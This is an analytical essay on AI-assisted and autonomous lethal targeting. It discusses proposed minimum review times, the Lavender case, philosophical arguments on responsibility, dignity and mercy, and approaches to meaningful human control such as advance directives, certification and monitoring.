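Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that the law should require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships and vehicles. It would exempt defences against incoming rockets and missiles, and commanders could waive it when the need was urgent.

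Viteznik bases the number mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from a self-driving car. With less than about three seconds, they can't form even a minimal picture of the road. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds and then levels off. She also cites research in which soldiers got worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

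Neither comparison fits targeting very well. A driver has to notice a lorry visible in the next lane. An officer approving an air strike may have to work out whether a phone still belongs to the man who bought it, and there is no reason to think this kind of understanding levels off after seven seconds. The ten-second finding concerns information that arrives late, so it is weak evidence about the drawbacks of giving people longer to think.

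The rule would still stop a weapon from firing at a vehicle the instant its software recommended the attack, and it would give an operator a chance to notice an obvious mistake, such as a friendly vehicle in the picture. The delay would do little harm when no one is under imminent threat.

But Viteznik's proposed five-second minimum would have allowed every approval B. described, since he spent 20 seconds on each target. An operator who took exactly five seconds per target could approve 720 an hour. If ten recommendations arrived together, the same five seconds might count for all of them, unless the law also required someone to look at each one. Viteznik cites the Tornado shootdown and puts the Patriot crew's time at under ten seconds, but according to the British inquiry they had 60 seconds, 12 times her minimum, and still fired. She accepts that five seconds would have made it possible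 to fix that problem but wouldn't have fixed it.

Her own opening example shows why more time would not be enough. A naval officer sees that the software is 94% confident that a boat is hostile. She has no time to ask what accounts for the other 6%, or whether the radio signal came from the boat in the picture. If her screen shows only the score, five more seconds would only let her read it again. She needs the underlying evidence, training to interpret it, and permission to say no without getting in trouble with her superiors. A limit on how many targets each reviewer may approve in a shift would probably help the officer more than a minimum delay, because it would stop a commander from shortening reviews whenever the number of targets rises.

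### Assistive in form, replacement in effect

If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender assisted people only on paper. An officer approved each target, but the program's classification of a man as a militant normally took effect without anyone judging his case, so the software had replaced people in that decision. Automation bias only partly explains this, since the army had reportedly told officers that they didn't need to check.

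A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered Lavender, because it isn't a weapon and people approved and carried out the bombing. An army could also comply with such a ban by having a person press "approve" before an otherwise autonomous weapon fires. The ban might still be worthwhile against weapons that hunt for people without contact with an operator, but it wouldn't ensure human judgement unless it came with rules about what approval requires.

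B. defended relying on the program, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That may be a reason to let a machine decide, but it doesn't justify the approval step, to which he said he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

Defenders of human approval can reply that even a hurried approval leaves an identifiable person who could have refused. This has some value, because courts can question that person, and an officer who sees a strike go wrong can decline to approve the next one. People who take part can also tell others what happened. The public knows about the 20 seconds only because officers talked to journalists, and B. said he did so partly because he believed the policy had made Israelis less safe.

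An officer with 20 seconds to review a target can refuse a policy much more easily than he can catch a mistake. He can object to killing 15 civilians for one junior militant without knowing anything about the man, but nothing he sees would tell him that the man is actually the militant's brother. If the brother dies, holding the officer responsible for the mistake seems unfair unless he could have insisted on a longer check.

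The officers did make decisions with large consequences, but mostly at points other than the approval of individual names. One officer recalled that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to the system that tracked when targets came home. It struck him as a serious decision only in retrospect.

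## Is it wrong to leave killing to a machine that makes fewer mistakes?

Suppose an army could show that its autonomous weapon would kill 60 civilians in a campaign where its soldiers would kill 100. No army has shown anything like this, but the example sets aside the simplest objection to such weapons, that they would kill the wrong people more often. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that machines shouldn't make life-and-death decisions, however well they could make them. If he is right, something about machine killing must be bad enough to justify up to 40 extra civilian deaths.

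Philosophers have proposed several reasons why it could be wrong to leave killing to a machine, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Perhaps nobody is responsible when the machine kills wrongly, or perhaps being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. Others point out that a machine can't act for the right reasons and can't choose to spare someone.

### Programmer, commander or machine

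In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who uses a candle properly is responsible if it burns down the house, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. Machines that learn disrupt this way of assigning responsibility, because neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what such a machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift has to try things out to learn, so it will make some mistakes even if everyone has done their job.

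One way to close the responsibility gap would be to have an expert check each decision and take responsibility for it. Matthias considers this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, but dismisses it in a footnote. He says nobody would need the software if an expert were always available to check it.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its software had a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

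Sparrow first considers the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, the army accepted the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it will make choices that the programmers could not predict or control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be taking the blame for the machine's decisions.

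The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move other people to pity. Damaging a robot that can't suffer that way, or docking its pay, wouldn't count as punishment. A machine that could suffer that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk of death.

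According to Sparrow, fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks people owe their enemies at least this much, because killing them when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin. Their families are also entitled to know who killed them and why. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but that would be unfair to the officer.

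### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Sparrow dismisses the commander's responsibility too quickly. Alex Leveringhaus points out in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) that people who deploy an autonomous weapon know it may do things they can't foresee, and they choose to expose others to that risk. A commander can be reckless without knowing which mistake the weapon will make.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make a similar point about Sparrow's analogy between autonomous weapons and child soldiers, who make real choices but aren't fully responsible for them. They reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is clearly responsible for the killings by children his group abducted in Uganda. The adults who helped him arm the children are responsible too, since handing a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent at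 best.

These replies give good grounds for blaming a commander who uses a bad weapon. The grounds are weaker if the commander chose a weapon that kills 60 civilians instead of 100, because choosing the safer option is neither reckless nor negligent. If that weapon bombs surrendering soldiers on a rare occasion, it is hard to say what the commander did wrong. So the gap is most likely to appear with the weapons this section is about, those that make fewer mistakes.

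Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is to blame for a weapon's mistake, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong to use. They compare the weapon to a bridge, which engineers must build to a required standard of reliability. If a seven-tonne lorry brings down a bridge with a five-tonne limit, the driver is to blame, and if the bridge falls because its concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere.

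Autonomous weapons could work the same way. A public authority would decide how reliably the weapon must tell civilians from combatants, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If the standard allowed one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants, and everyone had done their part, nobody would be to blame for the attack on the civilian.

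Whether such a standard is fair to civilians depends on how it distributes risk. Simpson and Müller build on an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| What the government does | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Lowers everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
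| Lowers most people's risk by raising other people's | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Lowers everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The policy with 11 deaths seems wrong even though it saves more people than the policy with 20, because a million people end up with five times their original risk for the benefit of everyone else. The policy with 10 deaths is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon could be like the policy with 10 deaths, removing the risk to the army's own soldiers while lowering the risk to the enemy's civilians. They would allow a weapon only if it endangers those civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as is technologically feasible.

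This is a better test than comparing total deaths, because a weapon that killed 60 civilians instead of 100 could still be unfair if it made most people safer but was much more likely than a soldier to shoot farmers carrying long tools. The requirement to keep the risk as low as possible also suggests that an army should keep human approval wherever it would prevent further deaths.

Human organisations already cause deaths for which no one person is to blame. Many people's failures led the Patriot battery to shoot down the British Tornado, for example. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Sparrow allows for accidents like these and condemns only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Those wouldn't include an autonomous weapon that mostly does what its commander intended.

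Patrick Taylor Smith suggests in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023) that treating responsibility as collective could help with both problems. States already accept something like this. Leveringhaus mentions that the United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales shot civilians, although he had acted outside the chain of command.

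A state can pay compensation without any person answering for what happened. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that "responsibility gap" covers four problems: no one may be culpable, no one may be able to explain what happened, officials may not answer to the public, and people may not take active steps to prevent harm. An army that can't find a culprit can still address the other three.

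If Sparrow's argument works, it forbids any highly autonomous weapon that kills people, including one that hunts tanks with crews inside. It doesn't forbid today's weapons, which Sparrow likens to other long-range weapons that may go astray. He would have to prefer 100 civilian deaths for which someone is responsible to 60 for which no one is. Respect for the victims is a strange reason to prefer that, since 40 more people would die. His better reason is that war would become much worse if nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes. An army that never has to answer for its weapons has less incentive to keep the number of deaths at 60. This is a strong argument for inspections and liability, but a much weaker one for a ban.

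### Blaming the nearest person

An army can also try to close the responsibility gap by deciding in advance who will take the blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. If a general volunteers, Sparrow's complaint about unfairness is much weaker, and the general has a strong reason to insist on testing. It would still be odd to imprison someone for an act he neither committed nor foresaw. The generals most willing to volunteer might also underestimate the risk the most.

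In practice, the blame may fall on someone much more junior. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, misread what was happening. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about their mistakes.

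Similarly, after the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the employee in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring a self-driving car, which people are known to do badly.

Asaro says people bear less responsibility for decisions they had to make without enough time, information or training, and that anyone who designs a system to produce such decisions is acting irresponsibly. By this standard, it would be unfair to blame an operator who has half a second to override a gun for what it hits. Adding a nominal supervisor to a fast weapon to satisfy Sparrow would therefore create a scapegoat without improving the decisions. It would be more honest to question the people who chose the weapon, set its limits and sent it out.

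### Dignity

Asaro's own case against autonomous weapons starts with trials. A defendant has a right to question whether a rule fits the circumstances, and to appeal to someone who can understand the answer. Asaro thinks replacing the judge with a computer would destroy this right, even if the computer's verdicts were better. He applies the same reasoning to killing. The law of war requires attackers to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but there is no fixed formula for converting one into the other, and he thinks the value of those lives in a particular case depends partly on someone deliberating about it. Even if a machine reached the same answer as a good commander, nobody would have deliberated.

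Christof Heyns was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he told the Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons might be unacceptable even if they could follow the law, partly because robots should not have the power of life and death over people. He said that machines "lack morality and mortality", as quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). He seems to mean that a machine can't understand what it takes from people by killing them, because it can't die itself.

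The obvious reply is that much of the killing in war already shows no such understanding. Leveringhaus gives the example of an artillery crew, who fire at enemy positions without knowing which soldiers will die. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw the people they hit. Leveringhaus concedes that an autonomous weapon selects which enemy soldier to attack, but thinks this is no worse than a shell landing on one soldier rather than another by chance. A person has still made the larger choice to attack enemy soldiers. Heyns (2017) likewise accepts that humans remain in the wider decision-making loop even when a computer picks the target.

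Landmines also kill impersonally, but defenders of the dignity argument can use them to support their case. Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. More than 160 countries have joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but the main reason for the treaty was the number of civilians the mines maimed, so it only modestly supports a principle about dignity.

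The comparison with artillery is harder to answer. The best reply is that an officer who orders a barrage picks a place and a time and can ask who is there. He can call it off if he hears that families have moved back into the village. Someone who sends a weapon to search a district for several hours can't consider the people it will encounter, because nobody yet knows who they will be. Unlike a shell, the weapon also selects which people to kill.

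This answer identifies something missing from some autonomous attacks, but attacks carried out by people can lack it too. An officer who has watched a trench all morning and then sends an autonomous drone into it for five minutes has probably thought harder about the lives at stake than a bomber pilot who had only a set of coordinates. The important difference seems to be how much the person deciding to attack knew about the people at risk.

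Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to express respect for the enemy or actively express disrespect. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call this distinction illusory in a reply with the same title (2016). In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous killing dehumanises the weapons' users as well as their targets, because it makes killing routine and officially approved, which wears away moral restraint. If they are right, the figure of 60 might not last, since an army that stops thinking about the people it kills may also stop caring whether its weapons spare civilians. But testing this prediction about institutions would take years of observation.

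Leonard Kahn, writing in the collection edited by Lucas and colleagues, thinks the dignity argument supports restrictions on autonomous weapons but not a ban. A ban would need a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity, and he says its supporters haven't agreed on one. He holds that an action in a just war must at least be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from civilians, not target civilians, and minimise incidental harm to them. Kahn leaves open whether an autonomous weapon can meet this standard. If one could, his last condition might count against an army that had the weapon but instead sent soldiers who killed 40 more civilians than it would have.

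Asaro's principle, by contrast, covers every weapon that takes lives without a considered human decision, whether it targets individuals or occupied tanks. He treats missile defence as a borderline case that a treaty might exempt. He also says that no level of performance would change his mind about delegating lethal decisions, so he would oppose it however few civilians the machines killed.

But Asaro has a good reply to the figure of 40. A machine that distinguishes civilians from fighters better than soldiers do could advise the soldiers, who would then kill fewer than 100 civilians. If they killed 70 with its help, following Asaro's principle would lead to ten extra deaths instead of 40. Most of those ten would probably occur where a person has no time to decide or no connection to the weapon. The advice might not save that many lives, though, because people often make poor use of good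 advice.

Simpson and Müller show why moral philosophers who refuse to sacrifice one person for several others need not side with Asaro. If the weapon really lowers every civilian's risk, nobody is being sacrificed, and each civilian would have reason to choose it before the war began. Asaro could answer that people accept degrading treatment when the alternative is more dangerous, and that the treatment is still degrading. That may be true, but then it is odd for outsiders to insist on dignity when doing so makes the civilians less safe.

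### Acting for the right reasons

Jenkins and Purves argued against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), written with Bradley Strawser, who had earlier defended remote-controlled drones. They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine can't reproduce it. They also argue that even a machine that decided as well as a person, or better, wouldn't be deciding for the right reasons.

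The argument about rules is weaker than it looked in 2015, but the argument about reasons still stands. Matthias had already noted that neural networks can learn distinctions their trainers can't spell out, and modern AI systems learn mostly from examples. A machine could learn to sort cases as a good person would without understanding why they matter, but if it kills 60 civilians instead of 100, its lack of understanding isn't causing extra mistakes.

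Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that the reasons for killing matter as well as the results. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. When an army drawn mostly from that group invades his country, he enlists and kills many of the invaders, always obeying the laws of war. Something still seems wrong with him doing this, and with an army that knowingly sends him. Although a machine can't kill out of hatred, it also can't kill out of a concern for justice.

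The comparison may prove less than it seems to. The racist soldier presumably disturbs people because of his hatred, which a machine doesn't have. A landslide that killed the same invaders would also lack good reasons, and nobody would condemn it for that. The authors would reply that a landslide doesn't make decisions, whereas people would be giving the machine decisions that call for moral reasons.

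Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that this idea of a machine's decisions is incoherent, because a weapon can't make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Either the weapon is a real agent, and we should hold it responsible and consider its interests, or it carries out the decisions of the many people who designed, approved and launched it. In that case, their reasons are the ones that count. This is also a problem for Sparrow, whose argument depends on a machine independent enough to excuse its commander but not enough to take the blame. Robillard may be too strict, since children seem to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. But he is convincing about any weapon likely to exist soon, and the people who deploy it can act for good or bad reasons.

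Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that letting machines kill is always wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim that a machine's decisions are deficient in at least one respect, but the benefits could outweigh that deficiency. The argument also has little bearing on missile defence, because destroying a missile with no one aboard hardly requires a moral motive.

We can use their example to estimate how much it matters to act for the right reasons. Suppose an army must send either the racist soldier or a decent one who is so clumsy that he will kill 40 more civilians. Many people would reluctantly send the racist. If so, they think having the right reasons is worth fewer than 40 lives, and they should presumably be even less reluctant to send a machine, because it doesn't hate anyone.

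### The power not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in range who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he didn't. He explained later that he had come to shoot at fascists, and that a man holding up his trousers was plainly a fellow human being.

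Leveringhaus bases his objection on this kind of restraint. He thinks the ability to refuse to carry out an order distinguishes human agency in war. An autonomous weapon attacks once it has selected a target. The target has no right to mercy, but Leveringhaus argues that killing someone is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, particularly when the person has done nothing except be a soldier in the wrong place. Removing people from the moment of attack takes away the last chance to change the decision.

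Some human-operated weapons offer little of this chance either. Leveringhaus admits that it is hard to feel mercy for someone 15,000 feet below, though the pilot still has to decide whether to release the bomb. He also admits that a person supervising an automatic weapon may have almost no real ability to override it, which he thinks makes such weapons more troubling than people usually assume.

The power to refrain also means that a machine can make fewer mistakes than soldiers and still kill more people. Suppose the soldiers in the campaign kill 100 civilians and 1,000 enemy fighters, and spare another 50 fighters whom they could lawfully have shot. The machine kills 60 civilians and all 1,050 fighters. It makes fewer mistakes but kills ten more people. Which result is better depends on how much more the civilians' lives should count, and on how many of the 50 would have gone on to kill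 someone.

Nobody knows how often soldiers show this kind of mercy. The American military historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of US infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical Second World War battle, but later historians have found little evidence for the figure, and many of the men who held fire may simply have been afraid. An army could program some restraint into a machine, for example by forbidding it to attack anyone who is running away, but would be less likely to anticipate a detail like the trousers.

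Leveringhaus accepts that a large enough reduction in deaths could outweigh the loss of the power to refrain, because sparing an enemy soldier is usually a kindness and not a duty. He therefore doesn't claim that this power justifies a ban, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. He gives no figure, so it isn't clear whether 40 civilians would be enough. His argument applies most strongly to weapons that attack individuals, less to those that attack crewed vehicles, and hardly at all to missile defences, which don't target people. The independence that allows soldiers to show mercy also allows them to kill against orders, which may account for some of the 40.

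## Where can human judgement go when it cannot go into each decision?

Nobody can approve each shock from an implanted defibrillator in time, but people still make decisions about the device. A cardiologist chooses which patients get one and how fast the heart must beat before it acts. Clinic staff later read its record of shocks and change the settings if some were unnecessary. If the device keeps shocking a patient unnecessarily, a doctor can usually suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over it.

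People can therefore use their judgement before a system acts, while it is running, and afterwards. Some systems can also pass uncertain cases to a person, though a defibrillator has no time to do this. Armed forces could use all of these methods with weapons, and some philosophers think this could be enough to keep people in control.

### When human control is meaningful

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it requires. Asaro thinks a person must start each attack shortly before it happens. The researcher Mark Roorda thinks careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough.

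In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their answer on a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may know that he should go out and help someone in the street, but he can't act on that reason, however good it is, because his fear keeps him indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to people and machines acting together, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

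The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. To test this, we have to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. One program correctly told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it relied only on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that spares a house full of children meets the condition only if it spares the house because of the children.

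The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person's decision may come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we can trace responsibility for the crash back to the decision to drink.

Neither condition requires a person to judge each case, and having a person do so doesn't guarantee that a system meets them. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 chose to fire, but the battery still failed the tracking condition. Its commanders wanted to spare allied aircraft, but its software did not distinguish the descending jet from a missile.

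It is less clear whether the Patriot met the tracing condition. If an officer knew that tests had revealed such misclassifications and still approved the battery's use, responsibility traces back to that officer. If nobody who understood the fault had a say in the deployment, nobody was in meaningful control, even though a crew was sitting at the console.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory requires a system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. Conroy (2024) makes a related point about predictability in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, arguing that some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current wars came from AI that did exactly what people had asked it to do.

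### Deciding before the weapon leaves

With advance authorisation, a person decides before deployment which targets a system may act on, and where, when and under what conditions. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) write that deciding early gives people more time to think, but they know less about the situation in which the system will act.

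The more precise an early decision is, the more it settles. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, whose target someone has chosen before launch, with a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, and with an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The torpedo only carries out a human decision, whereas the vessel has to determine what counts as a threat. The researchers see no sharp line between these cases and would have experts judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

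*Meaningful Human Command* (2023), by Devitt (now Conroy), proposes a formal document for such decisions, called an advance control directive. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. The military version would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is suited to, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the weapon to keep records for later review.

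Devitt argues that an army should have a signed directive for any autonomous weapon it considers justified. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds to examine each step, and speed up the simulation of a long undersea patrol so that nobody's attention drifted. Devitt adds that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information can't be morally responsible for the result. She doesn't claim that a directive would make any particular weapon acceptable.

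The medical precedent is not very encouraging. Devitt says there is plenty of evidence that advance care directives aren't linked to the outcomes that matter, citing a 2020 opinion piece by the physician Sean Morrison. Patients can't foresee the choices they will face, and their condition can change quickly. Devitt replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that it won't depart from what they authorised. This helps if the directive was right, but makes things worse if it left something out. A doctor can see that a patient's situation isn't the one the patient had in mind when signing, and can ask the family what the patient would have wanted.

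The two kinds of directive also differ morally. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, whereas a commander's concerns the lives of other people, who haven't agreed to it. The commander's signature can therefore establish who is responsible, but it can't substitute for those people's consent.

Military plans fail for the same reason as medical ones. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She also imagines an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat and could help the people on board, but only by revealing its own position. The vessel may sail on if nobody thought of this situation when writing the directive.

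### A radar at sea and a rifle in the city

Suppose a commander authorises a weapon to attack one type of warship radar within a 10 km by 10 km area of open sea for 30 minutes. Another commander authorises a weapon to attack armed men anywhere in a city for a day. Both weapons select their own targets, but the first commander has set much tighter limits on what the weapon can attack, where and for how long.

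The commander at sea can find out almost everything that might be in the square. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 14 kilometres in half an hour, so searching the square and the surrounding 14 kilometres would reveal any cargo ship that could get there in time. Merchant ships use radar too, so the order has to name the type of radar. If the only ship with that type is an enemy frigate, the commander has in effect chosen the frigate.

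| Question | Radar weapon at sea | Weapon for armed men in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what will it attack? | The commander knows, if the search found one such ship | The weapon selects people who match a description |
| Is the target lawful? | The commander can establish this from the ship | The weapon must tell fighters from police officers and guards |
| Who else might die? | The commander can estimate this before launch | It depends on the street and the hour |
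| Is the attack worth the harm? | The commander can weigh this for the ship | Nobody has weighed it for the particular man |

Sinking the frigate could kill more than a hundred sailors, while each attack in the city might kill one man. But the attack on the frigate is the only one that a person has considered individually.

The longer an authorisation lasts, the more likely it is to go out of date. Suppose that in any hour there is a 2% chance of an event that would make the commander call off the attack, such as a ceasefire or families returning to a district. The chance that such an event has happened is about 1% after 30 minutes and 38% after a day.

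If the frigate's crew surrender, they might stop the ship and lower its flag, but a weapon that detects only radar signals can't detect either action. Switching off the radar might save them if the weapon hasn't stored the signal's location, though they may not know that. A commander who can still reach the weapon could abort the attack. Otherwise, the order relies on surrender being unlikely within half an hour. In the city, a fighter who throws his rifle away no longer fits the description, but one who raises his hands with the rifle still on his back does, as does a wounded man lying next to his rifle.

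Protecting civilians is a similar problem. The radar weapon wouldn't detect a fishing boat alongside the frigate, but the commander's search makes it unlikely that one is there. In a city, civilians are certain to come near armed men during the day. The weapon would have to detect a child in a doorway and hold fire every time, because its commander can't know in advance which doorway the child will be in.

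An army could make the city weapon more like the radar weapon by sending it to one building for ten minutes, after someone has watched the building and seen who is inside. But that would give up most of the benefit of a weapon that searches by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest a broader restriction, allowing armed land robots on open battlefields but not in towns. They add that some weapons may not be acceptable in any setting, which would amount to a ban.

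### Certifying the weapon

If a commander leaves some decisions to a weapon, someone should check beforehand that it can get them right. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, argues in her Technology and Society article that armed forces should certify autonomous weapons instead of insisting on human control of each use. She doubts that such control is worth much. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

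Cummings wants certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is lawful and specify the conditions for attacking it. Rigorous tests would also have to show that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings on well-mapped ground, because it compares the scene below with a stored digital map. She would also end the American policy that protects weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

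One of Cummings's examples shows a limit of testing the weapon. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because planners with faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates. The bomb hit those coordinates, so testing it would not have prevented the deaths. Cummings acknowledges that people make mistakes in choosing targets, but thinks it is at least clear who is accountable for those mistakes.

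Weapons that learn from data pose a greater difficulty. Cummings concedes that engineers don't know how to predict when image-recognition software will fail. The software she discussed in 2019 misidentified vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side, and such positions are common on battlefields. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but engineers still can't tell from a high average score which unfamiliar scenes will cause a mistake.

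An army would also need about 3,000 independent tests with no wrong attacks to be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions. That result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Engineers might have to repeat much of the testing after each software update.

Being better than people on average is also a weak standard. A weapon could identify tanks far more accurately than soldiers but be worse at recognising surrender, and still pass because tanks are more common than surrenders. A certifier would need a separate standard for each kind of mistake that matters. The weapon should also have to do better than soldiers advised by the same software, since an army that owns the software could use it to advise soldiers instead.

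### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can handle the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. For example, the short-list software that Sterz and colleagues describe can act on its own when only one answer makes the list, and let a person choose otherwise.

This can make review worthwhile even where checking every case would do harm. Suppose the hospital's recall software gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 cases with the lowest confidence scores. A radiologist corrects 40% of the errors she sees and overturns 5% of the correct decisions.

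| The radiologist reviews | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| All 1,000 cases | 32 | 46 | 94 |
| The 100 uncertain cases | 16 | 3 | 67 |

Reviewing a tenth of the cases works better because those cases contain far more errors for each correct decision. But the radiologist never sees the other 40 errors, because the software was confident in those cases. The experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that she may also find the uncertain cases harder and correct fewer than 40% of the errors in them.

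A weapon may need a person to make a moral choice, as well as to resolve uncertainty about what an object is. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a surveillance drone that flies by itself until someone notices civilians below. That person then decides whether to continue the search at low altitude or protect the civilians' privacy by flying higher. In another version, the drone has to detect that the situation calls for a moral decision, which it hands to a person without having to work out the right answer itself.

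The person taking over needs enough time to understand the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a bad handover to a car that suddenly returns control to its driver in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre. Handover also requires a communications link, which an enemy may jam. An enemy can also make the software produce wrong results with high confidence. Devitt imagines a sensor that reports a truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs.

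### Watching the system and stopping it

Some problems don't show up in any single case. A radiologist can't tell from one scan that the software has started to miss more bleeds in older patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting individual outputs from monitoring results across many cases. Monitoring may lead developers to retrain the software or a hospital to suspend it. Compliance staff can also step in if the system breaks legal rules or the hospital's contract with the supplier.

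The harm a fault does depends on how often it causes mistakes and how long people take to stop the system. If a faulty update makes the recall software miss one extra bleed a day, a hospital that reviews outcomes monthly may find that 30 patients have come to harm. Weekly reviews would reduce that to about seven, but with so few cases it is harder to tell a fault from bad luck.

Sterz and colleagues point out that people overseeing a system can't reduce risk if the stop button doesn't work or if everyone ignores their warnings. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on hiring software, they found that having two official overseers risked leaving neither clearly responsible.

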